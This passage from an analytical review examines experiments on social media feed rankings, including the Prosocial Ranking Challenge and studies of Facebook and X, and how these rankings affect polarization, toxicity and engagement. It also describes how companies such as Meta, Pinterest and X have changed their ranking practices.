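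Guess and colleagues had found that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the normal feed than in the chronological one, which made Facebook's algorithm seem to protect users against misinformation. Bagchi and colleagues examined separate Meta data on views of news articles and found that the share going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% over a period that overlapped with the experiment. They concluded that the temporary measures might explain much of the difference between the two feeds.

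If the measures caused the whole 24% fall and were in force throughout the experiment, then without them the normal feed's share of untrustworthy content would have been about 22% below the chronological feed's instead of 41%, roughly halving the advantage of Facebook's algorithm. This is only a rough estimate, because the two teams defined "untrustworthy" differently. Guess and colleagues counted posts by users with repeated reports against them, while Bagchi and colleagues used ratings of news sites.

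This also makes the finding on polarization less certain. If the emergency measures made the normal feed milder, people had less to gain from leaving it. Guess and colleagues had acknowledged in their paper that a different ranking system might have given different results. This general caution was fair, but readers couldn't tell from it that the system had changed during the experiment. The problem is probably smaller for the experiment on like-minded sources, because Facebook's algorithm ranked both groups' feeds.

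Bagchi and colleagues also point out that, unlike academics, companies do not register their plans in advance. A company that knows it is being studied could therefore make its algorithm look better for a few months. They do not show that Meta did this, and the election gave the company another obvious reason to make changes. But Meta has never published the dates and effects of most of the 63 changes.

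### Moving hostile posts on X

*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in November 2025) tested an extension on 1,256 American X users during the 2024 election campaign. A language model identified political posts and counted how many of the eight anti-democratic attitudes from Jia and colleagues' study each one expressed. The researchers treated a post as hostile if it expressed at least four. Before they changed the feeds, hostile posts made up 10.6% of what participants saw.

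The researchers ran two experiments side by side, each with its own control group. The extension left feeds unchanged for three days, then altered them for a week. In the first experiment, with 727 people, it moved hostile posts far down the feed, so that people saw 91% fewer of them than the control group did. In the second, with 529 people, it inserted hostile posts, and people saw 23% more. The researchers had no access to X's full stock of posts, so they took the inserted ones from other participants' feeds. Jia, who worked on both studies, told Northeastern University that they avoided removing posts because of possible concerns about censorship.

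The main measure was a feeling thermometer, which asks people to rate a group from 0 (very unfavorable) to 100 (very favorable). Researchers often calculate affective polarization by subtracting a person's rating of the other party from the rating of their own. Someone who gives their own party 80 and the other party 20 has a gap of 60. In the United States, the average gap has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year over the past few decades, according to Stray and colleagues.

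Piccardi and colleagues used only the rating of the other party. They collected it the day after the experiment and in short surveys within the feed, which also asked about emotions.

| Measure (0 to 100) | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth toward the other party, the day after | +2.11 | −2.48 |
| Warmth toward the other party, within the feed | +3.24 | −2.56 |
| Anger, within the feed | −5.05 | +5.13 |
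| Sadness, within the feed | −3.68 | +4.38 |

A two-degree shift would, for example, raise someone's rating of the other party from 20 to 22. Piccardi and colleagues equate the 2.11 degrees with about three years of change in American attitudes, which describes the size of the effect, not how long it lasts. When they asked participants after the experiment about their emotions over the previous week, they found no significant difference.

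The estimates are also imprecise. The 95% range is 0.15 to 4.06 degrees for the first experiment and −4.79 to −0.17 for the second, so either effect could be close to zero. The results are more convincing together, because they moved in opposite directions, as the researchers had predicted. Participants were unlikely to be giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted, because 74% said they had noticed no effect on their experience of X.

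Adding a few hostile posts changed people's feelings roughly as much as removing nearly all hostile posts. This would fit Nyhan and colleagues' suspicion that increases matter more than reductions, but the estimates are too uncertain to tell.

The effect on use is less clear. The 2024 preprint *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* reported no significant change in time spent, likes or reposts. According to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, the published version found that people shown fewer hostile posts spent slightly less time on X and liked fewer posts. The preprint also reported that political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. If that holds generally, a company could favor moderate political posts over hostile ones without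 losing much engagement.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In 2023, X let users choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one, so researchers could compare the two without an extension or the company's help. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid 4,965 Americans to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks. Because 24% had previously used the chronological feed, the researchers could study the effect of switching the algorithm on as well as off. The table compares people who switched feeds with people who stayed on their original one.

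| Measure | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | +0.14 SD | −0.06 SD (not significant) |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 SD | +0.04 SD (not significant) |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 SD | 0.00 SD |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 SD | +0.01 SD (not significant) |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 SD | 0.00 SD |

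Switching the algorithm on made people's views more conservative, but switching it off did not reverse this. Gauthier and colleagues think the accounts people follow explain why. X's algorithm showed fewer posts from news organizations (11% of the feed, compared with 27% in the chronological feed) and more from political activists. People new to the algorithm began to follow conservative activists. Even their chronological feeds then contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched.

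The same thing may have happened on Facebook. Removing the algorithm in 2020 left in place the pages and groups it had led people to join over the years. An experiment that switches an algorithm off can therefore show no effect even if the algorithm changed people's views in the past.

This explanation is plausible but not proven. Only about 1,200 of the participants started on the chronological feed, and they had chosen it themselves. Adjusting for age, education and similar traits didn't remove the difference between switching on and switching off, but this group may have differed from the other participants in other ways, such as how much they like to be in control. The changes in opinion also seem to have come from Republicans and independents, with Democrats largely unaffected.

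### Do toxic posts keep people on a platform?

*Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2025) tested how toxicity affects engagement. The researchers recruited 742 people, mostly through advertisements on Twitter, and recorded their normal use of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for two weeks. For the next six weeks, an extension hid toxic text from half of them, using the same threshold as the later study of toxicity and mental health by some of the same researchers. It hid about 7% of posts, comments and replies.

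People with the filter used the three platforms less, and an index of their engagement fell by 0.054 standard deviations. On Facebook, they spent 1.3 fewer minutes a day, a 9% drop, and saw 27% fewer advertisements. They also spent 1.8 more minutes a day on other websites, mainly social media such as Reddit. A company that reduces toxicity when its competitors don't may therefore lose users' time to them.

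The result doesn't mean people enjoyed the filtered feed less. In a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people, those who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to open the comments. But there were signs that people would have to be paid more to read hateful posts again than to read similar neutral ones, which suggests they clicked out of curiosity rather than pleasure. People didn't need extra payment to reread posts that were merely profane, and they found them more entertaining than the clean versions.

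### Why the results differ

The experiments varied greatly in how much hostility they removed from feeds. Nyhan and colleagues selected posts by who had published them, which reduced uncivil posts by only 1.24 a day. Piccardi and colleagues selected posts by what they said. Their participants saw an average of 158 posts a day, of which about 17 would normally have been hostile, and the extension removed roughly 15 of those from view. The two teams defined hostility differently, but the gap is too large for that to explain.

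If thermometer ratings vary as much on X as they did in Jia and colleagues' experiment, two degrees is about 0.1 SD. The study of like-minded sources would easily have detected an effect of that size, so sample size doesn't explain the different results.

Engagement also depends on what else people lose when hostile content is removed. Nyhan and colleagues replaced far more of the feed than the toxicity filter did, yet time on Facebook hardly changed, so departing from a company's preferred ranking does not automatically drive people away.

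The length of the test and the timing of the questions may explain some of the other differences. Milli and colleagues asked about each tweet as soon as people had read it, and found that X's ranking made them feel worse about the other side. Gauthier and colleagues asked after seven weeks and found no such effect. Piccardi and colleagues found a smaller effect the day after the experiment than within the feed. Hostile posts may mostly cause a brief reaction, which would explain these results. But the longer tests also made weaker changes to hostile content, so only a test that demotes hostile posts for months could show which explanation is right. Stray and colleagues later tested five other rankings for six months.

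The experiments also started from different baselines. Politics and social issues made up 32% of what Piccardi and colleagues' participants saw, partly because the researchers had excluded people whose feeds were less than 5% political. Facebook feeds in 2020 contained less politics, and for part of the time emergency measures were already reducing the worst political content. The two-degree shift therefore applies to people who see a lot of politics on X, and will probably be smaller for the average user of a less political platform.

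### When everyone's feed changes

Each of these experiments changed the feeds of only a tiny share of a platform's users, so nobody who writes posts would have noticed. The extensions on X and in the toxicity experiment each altered what a few hundred people saw. The study of like-minded sources altered the feeds of about 12,000 people, when 231 million people in the United States used Facebook monthly. If a company demoted hostile posts for everyone, politicians and activists who depend on attention would see their audiences shrink, and many would change what they write, as Polish political parties said they did after Facebook's 2018 change. Some might become more civil, while others might learn to express the same contempt in words that the classifier misses.

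In the toxicity experiment, ordinary users with the filter wrote posts and comments that were 30% less toxic on Facebook and 25% less toxic on Twitter, although the extension didn't change what they wrote. This suggests that if everybody had the filter, there would be less toxicity to hide, and the total effect could be larger than the experiment measured. Stray and colleagues expect a change made by the company itself to reduce polarization more than their extension did, partly because creators would have new incentives. That is reasonable, but a test on scattered individuals can't confirm it.

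One way to find out would be to change the ranking for a whole community at once, so that it affects both writers and most of their readers. Companies could do this, but outsiders who rely on an extension could not easily persuade everyone to install it.

Condom-Tibau and colleagues hope that open platforms will give researchers more freedom. Bluesky, a social network built on an open technical standard, lets outsiders build their own feeds, apps and moderation services, so researchers could do the ranking themselves instead of rearranging the company's results. The group compared the older methods and found that none combines a realistic setting with even moderate independence, experimental control, legal and ethical safeguards, and reproducibility.

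Researchers have used Bluesky to study alternative feeds during political events and to test ways of reducing emotional manipulation. *Open Platform Field Experiments* gives a detailed plan for such a test but reports no results. People on Bluesky may also respond differently from those who stayed on Facebook or X. Even on Bluesky, a custom feed with a few thousand readers would probably be too small to change what anybody writes.

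## What did the Prosocial Ranking Challenge find?

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge compared five new rankings on Facebook, X and Reddit at once and kept them running for months, whereas Piccardi and colleagues had altered one kind of post on one platform for a week. Jonathan Stray and six others ran the project from Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI and invited other researchers to propose the rankings. They called it "prosocial" because the rankings were meant to improve relations between people or groups.

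### How the organizers chose the rankings

In January 2024, Stray and colleagues announced a contest with $60,000 in prizes. Each team had to submit a prototype "ranker", a program that reorders a list of posts and can also add or remove posts. Up to ten finalists would get $1,000 each and a month to make their ranker fast and secure enough for real users. Those who managed it would share another $50,000.

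A panel of academics judged the anonymous entries, looking for a plausible theory of how the ranking would work, an effect large enough to measure, and a change that seemed desirable. A ranker also couldn't make feeds so unpleasant that people would quit the experiment, which ruled out drastic changes.

The judges picked eight finalists from 21 entries, according to the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's blog. One finalist wanted to warn people against scrolling further when the good posts ran out. Another wanted to demote links to unreliable news sites. The organizers tested neither. They chose only three winners because they weren't sure how many participants they could recruit, as they explained in their *Experiment Launched! Project Midpoint Update*.

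The organizers then added two rankers from outside the contest, both based on Jigsaw's bridging attributes. Jigsaw helped fund the challenge, but the organizers say that none of the funders attached conditions to their money.

### What the five rankers did

The two Jigsaw rankers only reordered posts and comments. The three contest winners added posts from outside the user's feed.

- *Uprank Bridging* (Jigsaw) sorted items by the average of six scores: reasoning, personal story, shared interests, compassion, respect and curiosity.
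- *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* (Jigsaw) used the same average but subtracted points for hostile and divisive language.
- *Diverse Approval* (contest) replaced posts about politics and social issues with others that a language model expected both an average Republican and an average Democrat to find valuable, interesting and engaging.
- *Challenging Stereotypes* (contest) replaced the most political fifth of the feed with posts that contradict political stereotypes, such as news that Texas produces more solar energy than California. It also showed people posts they would probably disagree with from sources they usually agreed with, and the reverse.
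- *Add News* (contest) inserted posts from 95 reliable news outlets across the political spectrum, matched to topics the user already read about. These made up at most 15% of a user's daily posts, and the ranker removed nothing.

The formula for the second Jigsaw ranker was:

score = bridging − ½ × divisive rhetoric − ½ × toxicity

Divisive rhetoric includes fearmongering, stereotyping, scapegoating and moral outrage. Toxicity includes insults and threats. In this example, which uses invented scores, the angry political post from earlier tells a moving personal story and argues its case well, but it also insults people.

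| Post | Bridging | Divisive rhetoric | Toxicity | Score without subtraction | Score with subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: an angry political post | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 − 0.3 − 0.2 = 0 |
| B: a how-to guide | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| C: a friend's photo | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

*Uprank Bridging* would put the political post first, and the version that subtracts points would put it last.

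The team dropped Jigsaw's "nuance" score because it mostly picked out long comments. They did not systematically check the language model's predictions of what Republicans and Democrats would like, so a poor result for *Diverse Approval* may be due to inaccurate predictions rather than the idea itself.

### How they ran the test

Participants installed a Chrome extension on a desktop or laptop computer. The extension assigned two-sevenths of them to a control group and one-seventh to each ranker. For at least the first two weeks, everyone kept their normal feed. After that, the control group's posts passed through the same server as the other groups' posts, which returned them unchanged after the same half-second wait, so that slower loading would not distort the comparison.

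Before the first rankers started in September 2024, Beknazar-Yuzbashev (2024), in *Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, registered ten main outcomes:

- mental health
- support for partisan violence
- beliefs about the other side's support for violence
- affective polarization
- empathy for the other side
- political knowledge
- meaningful connections on the platforms
- other good and bad experiences there
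- negative emotions
- social media use

The researchers later merged the two outcomes about connections and experiences into one index, because both used questions from the Neely Social Media Index.

The main analysis pooled all five rankers, so it tested whether rankings designed by informed researchers could help at all, not which ranker was best. It used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in the control group from the change in the treated group. For example, if the gap between people's ratings of the two parties fell from 41 to 40 degrees with the new rankings and rose from 41 to 41.5 without them, the estimated effect would be −1.5 degrees.

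The experiment lasted until February 2025, but participants answered the last survey in January. By then the Jigsaw rankers had been running for about 18 weeks, and the contest winners for about 14 weeks on X and Reddit and less than 12 on Facebook. The results on attitudes therefore cover three to four months of new rankings, not the six months given in the project's summary.

### The results

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* summarizes the findings. This table gives the pooled effects compared with the control group.

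| Outcome | Effect |
|---|---|
| Affective polarization | −0.027 SD |
| Experiences on the platforms | −0.038 SD |
| Trust in people in general (a secondary outcome) | +1.7 points out of 100 |
| Well-being | −0.003 SD (not significant) |
| Support for partisan violence | +0.020 SD (not significant) |
| News knowledge | −0.024 SD (not significant) |
| Time on Facebook | −0.37 minutes a day |
| Time on Reddit | −0.20 minutes a day |
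| Time on X | +0.32 minutes a day |

The polarization measure combines feeling thermometers with questions about how comfortable people are having friends in each party. On the thermometers alone, the gap between the parties narrowed by 1.5 degrees, from about 40. Slightly more than half the overall reduction came from people cooling toward their own party, and the rest from warming toward the other.

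People reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. They also scored no higher on tests of news knowledge, even with *Add News*, which its designers built partly to increase knowledge. However, each test had only five headlines, some of them false, so it could easily have missed a small gain.

The rankers differed, but the study was too small to show which was best. An asterisk marks effects that are statistically significant at the 5% level.

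| Ranker | Polarization | Experiences | Minutes a day on all three platforms |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Add News* | −0.044 SD* | −0.068 SD* | −0.03 |
| *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* | −0.042 SD* | −0.016 SD | −0.06 |
| *Challenging Stereotypes* | −0.020 SD | −0.064 SD* | +0.06 |
| *Uprank Bridging* | −0.015 SD | −0.025 SD | −0.26 |
| *Diverse Approval* | −0.011 SD | −0.010 SD | −0.30* |

*Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* looks like the most promising of the five because it reduced polarization without a significant loss on either of the other measures. The Prosocial Design Network's *Upranking Civility* describes the evidence for promoting civil posts without demoting hostile ones as "a single null result".

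The organizers offered two guesses about why experiences got worse. One was that they had not tested the rankers on users and improved them first, as a company would. The other was that news about the other side may be depressing. The second guess fits the table, since the two rankers with the clearest harm both added news or political posts that people had not chosen to follow.

### Is the fall in polarization real?

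The effect is very small. Given the margin of error, it could be anywhere from almost zero to about 0.05 SD, and the 1.5-degree change on the thermometers is not quite significant by itself. The organizers equate it with two and a half years of rising polarization in the United States, but this comparison, like the similar one from Piccardi and colleagues, is only about size.

The organizers also say their 1.5-degree result compares well with the 2.1 degrees Piccardi and colleagues found. But that study measured only warmth toward the other party, while the organizers measured the change in the gap in warmth toward the two parties. If warmth toward the other party accounted for a little under half of that change, as it did in the full index, the comparable figure is about 0.7 degrees.

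Testing ten outcomes also makes a false positive more likely. If the rankings had no effect and the outcomes were unrelated, the chance of at least one significant result would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A common correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.5% here. Based on the published figures, a change in polarization as large as the observed fall, in either direction, would occur by chance about 2% of the time, so that result would not pass. The finding of worse experiences would pass, at about 0.2%.

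This correction is strict, and earlier experiments had given the researchers good reason to expect a change in polarization. All five rankers also moved polarization in the same direction. This is weaker evidence than five separate experiments would provide, because all five rankers shared a control group, and an unusual control group would have shifted all five estimates together. A small reduction in polarization still seems more likely than none, but there is stronger evidence that the rankings made people's experience slightly worse.

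### Who stayed to the end?

The researchers lost most of their participants along the way.

| Stage | People |
|---|---|
| Installed the extension | 17,095 |
| Completed the first survey | 16,823 |
| Kept the extension for at least a week | 9,386 |
| Answered the survey before the election | 5,700 |
| Answered the final survey | 3,739 |

Only 22% of those who installed the extension answered the final survey. The organizers think many people left because they misunderstood when they would get paid. Beknazar-Yuzbashev had registered a best case of 12,000 final responses.

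These losses matter less than they might seem to. Nobody's feed changed in the first two weeks, so the thousands who left in the first week can't have been reacting to the new rankings. Among the rest, people with new rankings were as likely to answer a later survey as those in the control group, and the researchers found no sign that different kinds of people dropped out of the two groups. But the effect was 0.027 SD, which is small enough that even a slight, undetected difference in who dropped out could account for much of it.

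The participants who remained were not typical Americans. About 62% were Democrats or leaned Democratic, and all were willing to let researchers change their feeds for about $10. Polarization fell by about the same amount in both parties, so the partisan imbalance probably doesn't explain that result. It may have affected other results, since news knowledge scores fell by 0.15 SD among Republicans but did not fall among Democrats. However, that difference could be due to chance, because it is one of many subgroup comparisons.

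The organizers had planned for 1,500 people per ranker, enough to detect an effect of 0.1 standard deviations. The effects they found were less than half that size, so they could draw some conclusions about the five rankers together but few about any one of them. Recruiting more people would have been expensive. More than 250,000 people started the screening survey, and the whole project cost almost a million dollars.

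### Did engagement suffer?

The organizers argue that a platform could reduce polarization without losing engagement, citing the extra time people spent on X. However, Beknazar-Yuzbashev's main registered measure was total time across the three platforms, which fell by 0.19 minutes a day (about 2%). That change is not statistically significant.

The pooled figures for time are also odd because, on every platform, they match the figures for the two Jigsaw rankers alone to two decimal places. For X, the pooled figure is 0.32 minutes, but the five separate estimates average only 0.13, and *Diverse Approval* reduced time there by half a minute.

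The statistical model is the likely cause. It compares people who enrolled on the same day and whose new rankings started on the same day, and it gives most of the control group a start date in early September. The contest winners started a month later, so the model had nobody to compare most of their users with. If this explanation is right, the reported increase on X comes almost entirely from the two Jigsaw rankers.

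The separate results still support the organizers' broader point, since neither of the two rankers that significantly reduced polarization had a detectable effect on total time. A company would want more evidence, because losing half a minute on one platform could matter to it even if another platform gained the same amount. The extension also didn't record phone use, so the data can't show whether people spent less time on Facebook or moved to the app. The results so far don't cover retention, which Beknazar-Yuzbashev registered only as a secondary outcome.

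### Would the effect be larger if a platform did it?

The challenge's organizers expect the effects would be larger if platforms changed their own ranking algorithms. The browser extension couldn't change what people saw on their phones, where most social media use takes place. People who become less polarized also share less polarizing material, which would affect their friends. Politicians and journalists would also have a reason to write more constructive posts if those reached more people.

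The first reason is strong for participants who used their phones a lot. The other two depend on how writers respond. Clementson (2026) likewise argues in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* that ranking teaches people what kind of post spreads and gradually changes what everyone can see. But writers could also game Jigsaw's formula, for instance by opening an attack with a personal story and a few respectful phrases.

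The Jigsaw rankers also made a stronger change than a company probably would. They sorted the posts they received only by their own scores, without considering engagement, which moved each post by about 15 places in a list of 50. A company that depends on advertising would more likely add the bridging score to its existing formula with a modest weight.

The rankers also worked on text, and left photos and videos without captions where they were. This is a growing limitation. According to a Meta court filing cited in the Prosocial Design Network's *Prosocial Design After Social Media* (2026), content from friends or accounts they follow takes up only 17% of people's time on Facebook and 7% on Instagram. Most of the rest goes to recommended videos. A company could build classifiers for video, but nobody has shown that promoting "bridging" videos has the same effect.

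The organizers also say that the effects of a new algorithm are "permanent, and potentially compounding", unlike those of a single conversation or advertisement. They report that such one-off efforts reduce polarization by an average of 5.4 degrees but wear off. A company can leave a ranking in place for good, but the published results don't show whether its effect on people would last. They combine the survey before the election with the one in January, so a growing effect and a fading one could produce the same average.

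### Should a feed try to change political attitudes?

Even if a ranking worked perfectly, people could object that a company should not change how its users feel about political parties. People can have good reasons to dislike a party. If one party threatens somebody's rights and another defends them, feeling warmer toward the first party's supporters or cooler toward the second party is not obviously an improvement, yet the polarization index counts both changes as success.

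Stray and his co-authors reply that they want to make conflict constructive instead of destructive, not eliminate it or produce consensus. They draw on conflict resolution and on "agonistic" theories of democracy, which hold that a healthy democracy needs open disagreement between opponents who accept each other's right to take part. *Now You Can Choose a Constructive Feed* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) adds that constructive posts need not be polite and that anger can be constructive.

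This is a good answer to the criticism that they want everyone to agree, but the rankers did not follow it closely. *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* subtracted points for moral outrage, which Jigsaw defines as anger, disgust or frustration at people who seem to violate the author's ethical values. An angry but justified account of police violence could therefore lose points. *Challenging Stereotypes* did not add posts that its language model rated as strongly partisan or too pessimistic.

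The outcomes don't quite match the goal either. Support for political violence, the clearest sign of destructive conflict that the researchers measured, did not fall, and empathy for the other side did not increase. In Jia and colleagues' experiment, too, people felt warmer toward the other party but were no less willing to support undemocratic practices. A feed can apparently make people a little friendlier toward their opponents without changing which tactics they would support against them.

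Consent is another difficulty, because the recruitment survey didn't mention political attitudes. It said that researchers were "trying to make a better user experience" and would make small changes to what people saw. The organizers promised to debrief participants afterwards. A company that changed its ranking for everyone would normally not ask users for consent.

Since the experiment, the team has built MySky, an opt-in feed on Bluesky that favors posts it classifies as constructive and lets users adjust the ranking. It had more than 60,000 daily users by late August 2026, according to *GreenEarth is now MySky* (Stray, 2026). Josh Kramer introduces it in *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand* (DiResta and Kramer, 2026) by asking why companies should get to decide how people experience their apps.

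Letting users choose their feed answers much of the objection about consent, but the people who choose one for its constructive posts are probably not the ones who most enjoy partisan attacks. During the contest, the organizers wrote in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *Frequently Asked Questions* that they loved the idea of giving users control, but also wanted to find good defaults for the many people who won't use those controls.

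## How far did the companies change their practice?

Only the companies can set the defaults on their recommender systems. A company that claims to rank content according to human values may have published a commitment, begun to measure something new, added a term to its scoring formula, or given some staff the power to block a launch.

These measures differ in how much they change the feed. In the three-post example, the angry political post stays at the top if the company only commits to healthy debate, or if it runs a survey in which people say they regret seeing the post but nobody acts on the answers. Adding a new term to the formula can move the post down, but later launches may push it back up unless somebody can refuse them.

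| Company | Commitments | Measurement | Scoring formula | Power to block a launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Promised in 2018 to favor interaction with friends over passive scrolling | Large surveys of users' experiences, long holdouts | Quality terms and predicted survey answers, added to engagement | Executives had the last word, and two advisory teams lost their place |
| YouTube | Says it promotes authoritative sources | Surveys about videos and about the homepage | Predicted survey answers, lower rank for tabloid-style videos | Nothing public |
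| Pinterest | A public pledge and a guide for other companies | Surveys in the app | Quality labels, users' stated preferences about body type, hair and skin tone | Nothing public |
| X | Publishes its code | An occasional survey in the feed | Predicted actions with hand-set adjustments | Laid off its ethics team in 2022 |

The companies have changed their ranking formulas more than their critics usually acknowledge. They have changed much less about who can stop a launch, and most of those changes have been for the worse.

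### Quality terms that pay for themselves

Most large platforms give substantial weight to quality metrics. Cunningham and colleagues collected the companies' public statements about this. Google pays people to rate search content against written guidelines. YouTube predicts whether a video is sensationalist and whether it is authoritative, and LinkedIn predicts whether a post offers knowledge or advice. Facebook has used professional raters and fact-checkers' labels. It has also looked at how much traffic a website gets from outside Facebook, since a site with no audience of its own is more likely to be spam.

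Most of the evidence that these changes are good for business comes from YouTube's demotion of tabloid-style videos and Facebook's two-year holdout experiment, where quality terms reduced activity at first but increased it later.

The evidence for both results is limited. YouTube's result comes from an executive's account in a business book. Facebook's comes from an internal document, which covers the first month, and a journalist's book published in 2023, which covers the two years. Cunningham and colleagues give no figure for Facebook's long-run gain. Still, the two tests agree on the direction of the effect, and the workshop participants, who had seen their own companies' data, generally believed that many quality metrics raise long-term retention.

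The case is also narrow because it mostly concerns things like clickbait, which hardly anybody wants after seeing it. It doesn't follow that users would come back more often if a company promoted tolerance or little-known musicians.

In a 2022 analysis, Facebook went somewhat further. It used small negative signals, such as a click on the X in the corner of a post, to predict what each person would dislike, and added that prediction to the ranking. Users said 3.3% more often that a post was worth their time and 4.3% more often that it led to useful political discussions. Inflammatory viral content fell by 8 to 10%. These results are impressive given that people used negative reactions only about one two-hundredth as often as positive ones.

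YouTube researchers described a change in 2021 that aimed to cut "unhealthy" videos for the 5% of users who saw the most of them, instead of for the average user.

In 2021 and 2022, Facebook released lists of its 20 most-viewed posts and links, which let outsiders check part of its results. The Integrity Institute, an organization of people who have worked on platform safety, found that 60 to 80% of the posts failed basic checks, for instance because an anonymous account had copied them from elsewhere. A quality term should catch these posts first because each reached so many people, though the top 20 are not a fair sample of what people see.

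### Pinterest's pledge and field guide

Pinterest has publicized this more than any of its larger rivals. In July 2023 it launched the Inspired Internet Pledge with the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital. Companies that sign it promise to tune their products for emotional well-being, to listen to people who have experienced harm online, and to share what they learn. The pledge sets no numerical targets, so it would be hard to show that a company had broken it.

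The promise to share did produce a practical document, the "Field Guide to Non-Engagement Signals". The Integrity Institute's *Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* confirms that Pinterest worked on it with Berkeley and a partner organization. The guide recommends supplementing engagement data with in-app surveys and independent assessments of quality, which usually begin with people labeling posts by hand. According to Search Engine Land's *Pinterest shares algorithm insights as it shifts focus to non-engagement signals*, it also covers emotional well-being, retention, and using generative AI to label more content than people could. The guide leaves each company to decide what to do.

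Pinterest's chief executive, Bill Ready, uses the example of a car crash to explain the idea. He says people can't look away from one, but nearly all would say no if you asked them afterwards whether they'd like to see another.

Pinterest has acted most visibly on inclusivity in its own ranking. Users can state a preference about body type, hair pattern or skin tone, and Search Engine Land reports that Pinterest can then give priority to posts that match. Someone with tightly curled hair searching for hairstyles no longer has to scroll past pages of straight hair. This is a real change to the feed, made at the user's request. It is also easy for a company to make, because people who find what they were looking for have a reason to return.

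Emotional well-being is harder to optimize for because ranking changes seldom have a measurable effect on it. A company that tries will usually optimize for something narrower, such as showing fewer posts that people say upset them.

### The teams that lost their place

In December 2020, a month after the US election, Facebook broke up its civic integrity team, which had worked on election misinformation and other political harms. Frances Haugen, a former member, told the CBS program *60 Minutes* in October 2021 that this was when she stopped trusting the company to invest enough in safety. Facebook replied that it had moved the team into a larger one so that its methods could be used more widely. Both accounts may be right, because after a merger like this the engineers keep their jobs, but a manager who used to argue for their proposals may no longer take part in the decisions.

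Even before that, such arguments had often ended in a compromise on the company's terms. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2020 that Facebook's integrity staff had proposed reducing the influence of hyperactive users, who share far more than everyone else. Zuckerberg approved the change but told them to cut its weight in the ranking formula by 80%.

Meta closed its Responsible Innovation team in September 2022, according to the same newspaper. The team's roughly two dozen engineers, ethicists and others had advised product teams on the harm new features might do. Meta said most of them would continue similar work elsewhere in the company.

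Two months later, Twitter lost nearly all of its machine learning ethics team. Elon Musk bought the company at the end of October 2022 and laid off about half the staff within days. In 2021 the team had found that Twitter's automatic photo cropping favored white faces over Black ones and women over men, and Twitter largely stopped cropping photos that way. Luca Belli, a researcher on the team, had worked with Smitha Milli on inferring what users value from how they respond to notifications.

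There is little sign that any of these teams could stop a launch on its own authority. They could measure, advise and embarrass, which gave them some influence, but only while executives were willing to listen.

Companies were also wary of being seen to support the agenda. An employer kept Vendrov's and Nixon's names off early versions of the 2021 paper. Stray and colleagues don't say which employer or why, and the reasons may have been routine. So although the 2022 synthesis had authors from Meta, Google and Spotify, this shows only that people there cared about the subject, not that their employers had agreed to anything.

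### Meta turns politics down, then up again

Meta's treatment of political posts is the clearest case of a value entering the formula and leaving it again.

In January 2021, three weeks after the attack on the US Capitol, Zuckerberg told investors that users didn't want politics and fighting to take over their feeds. That year Facebook stopped counting predicted comments and shares when it ranked political posts. In the three-post example, the angry political post would lose its 0.50 points from comments, keep its 0.30 from clicks, and tie with the how-to guide. Two other platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that they also used modified rules to rank political and health content.

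The Wall Street Journal reported that politics made up less than 3% of what people saw in the Facebook feed by the start of 2023, down from about 6% around the 2020 election. It also reported that Facebook had tried a harsher reduction. During that trial, views of reputable news publishers fell by more than views of outlets that users trusted less, complaints about misinformation rose, and people gave less to charity through the site. Zuckerberg dropped the harsher version in mid-2022.

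In February 2024 Meta extended the policy, saying that Instagram and Threads would no longer recommend political posts from accounts people didn't follow unless they asked for them. In January 2025 it said it would bring political content back, and would rank political posts from accounts people follow much like any other posts, using signals such as likes and views. In the same announcement, Meta ended its fact-checking program in the United States, which had supplied one of its quality labels.

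Meta said users were tired of politics when it reduced political content in 2021, and that they wanted it back when it restored that content in 2025. Users who preferred less political content had no say in either decision. Tastes change, so Meta's statements may both have been true, but the first came just after the Capitol riot, for which many people blamed social media. The second came two weeks before Donald Trump, who had often accused Meta of censorship, returned to office.

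### What X's published code reveals

X has gone further than any other large platform in letting outsiders see its recommendation formula, although it took several attempts. NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics pointed out that Twitter's 2023 release lacked key parameters, features and data. A programmer who had looked for the trained models told Fortune (2023) that the release was "all hat and no cattle". The Knight First Amendment Institute noted that the formula gave predicted negative feedback a high weight, so users could improve their feeds by marking what they didn't want.

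On 10 January 2026 Musk promised to publish the new code within a week, including the code for advertisements, and to update it every four weeks. X released the code ten days later, but PPC Land (2026) found that the release lacked the weights, the training data and the advertising code. X added some advertising code and a small working model in May. Musk made a broader promise in July, and Hutchinson (2026) pointed out in *Elon Musk says he will open-source X codebase* that he had not fully kept earlier ones.

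The August release was 10 to 15 times larger and included the weights, according to a TechCrunch report that appears in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. Users who post regularly can also download a file that lists any labels X has applied to their account or posts.

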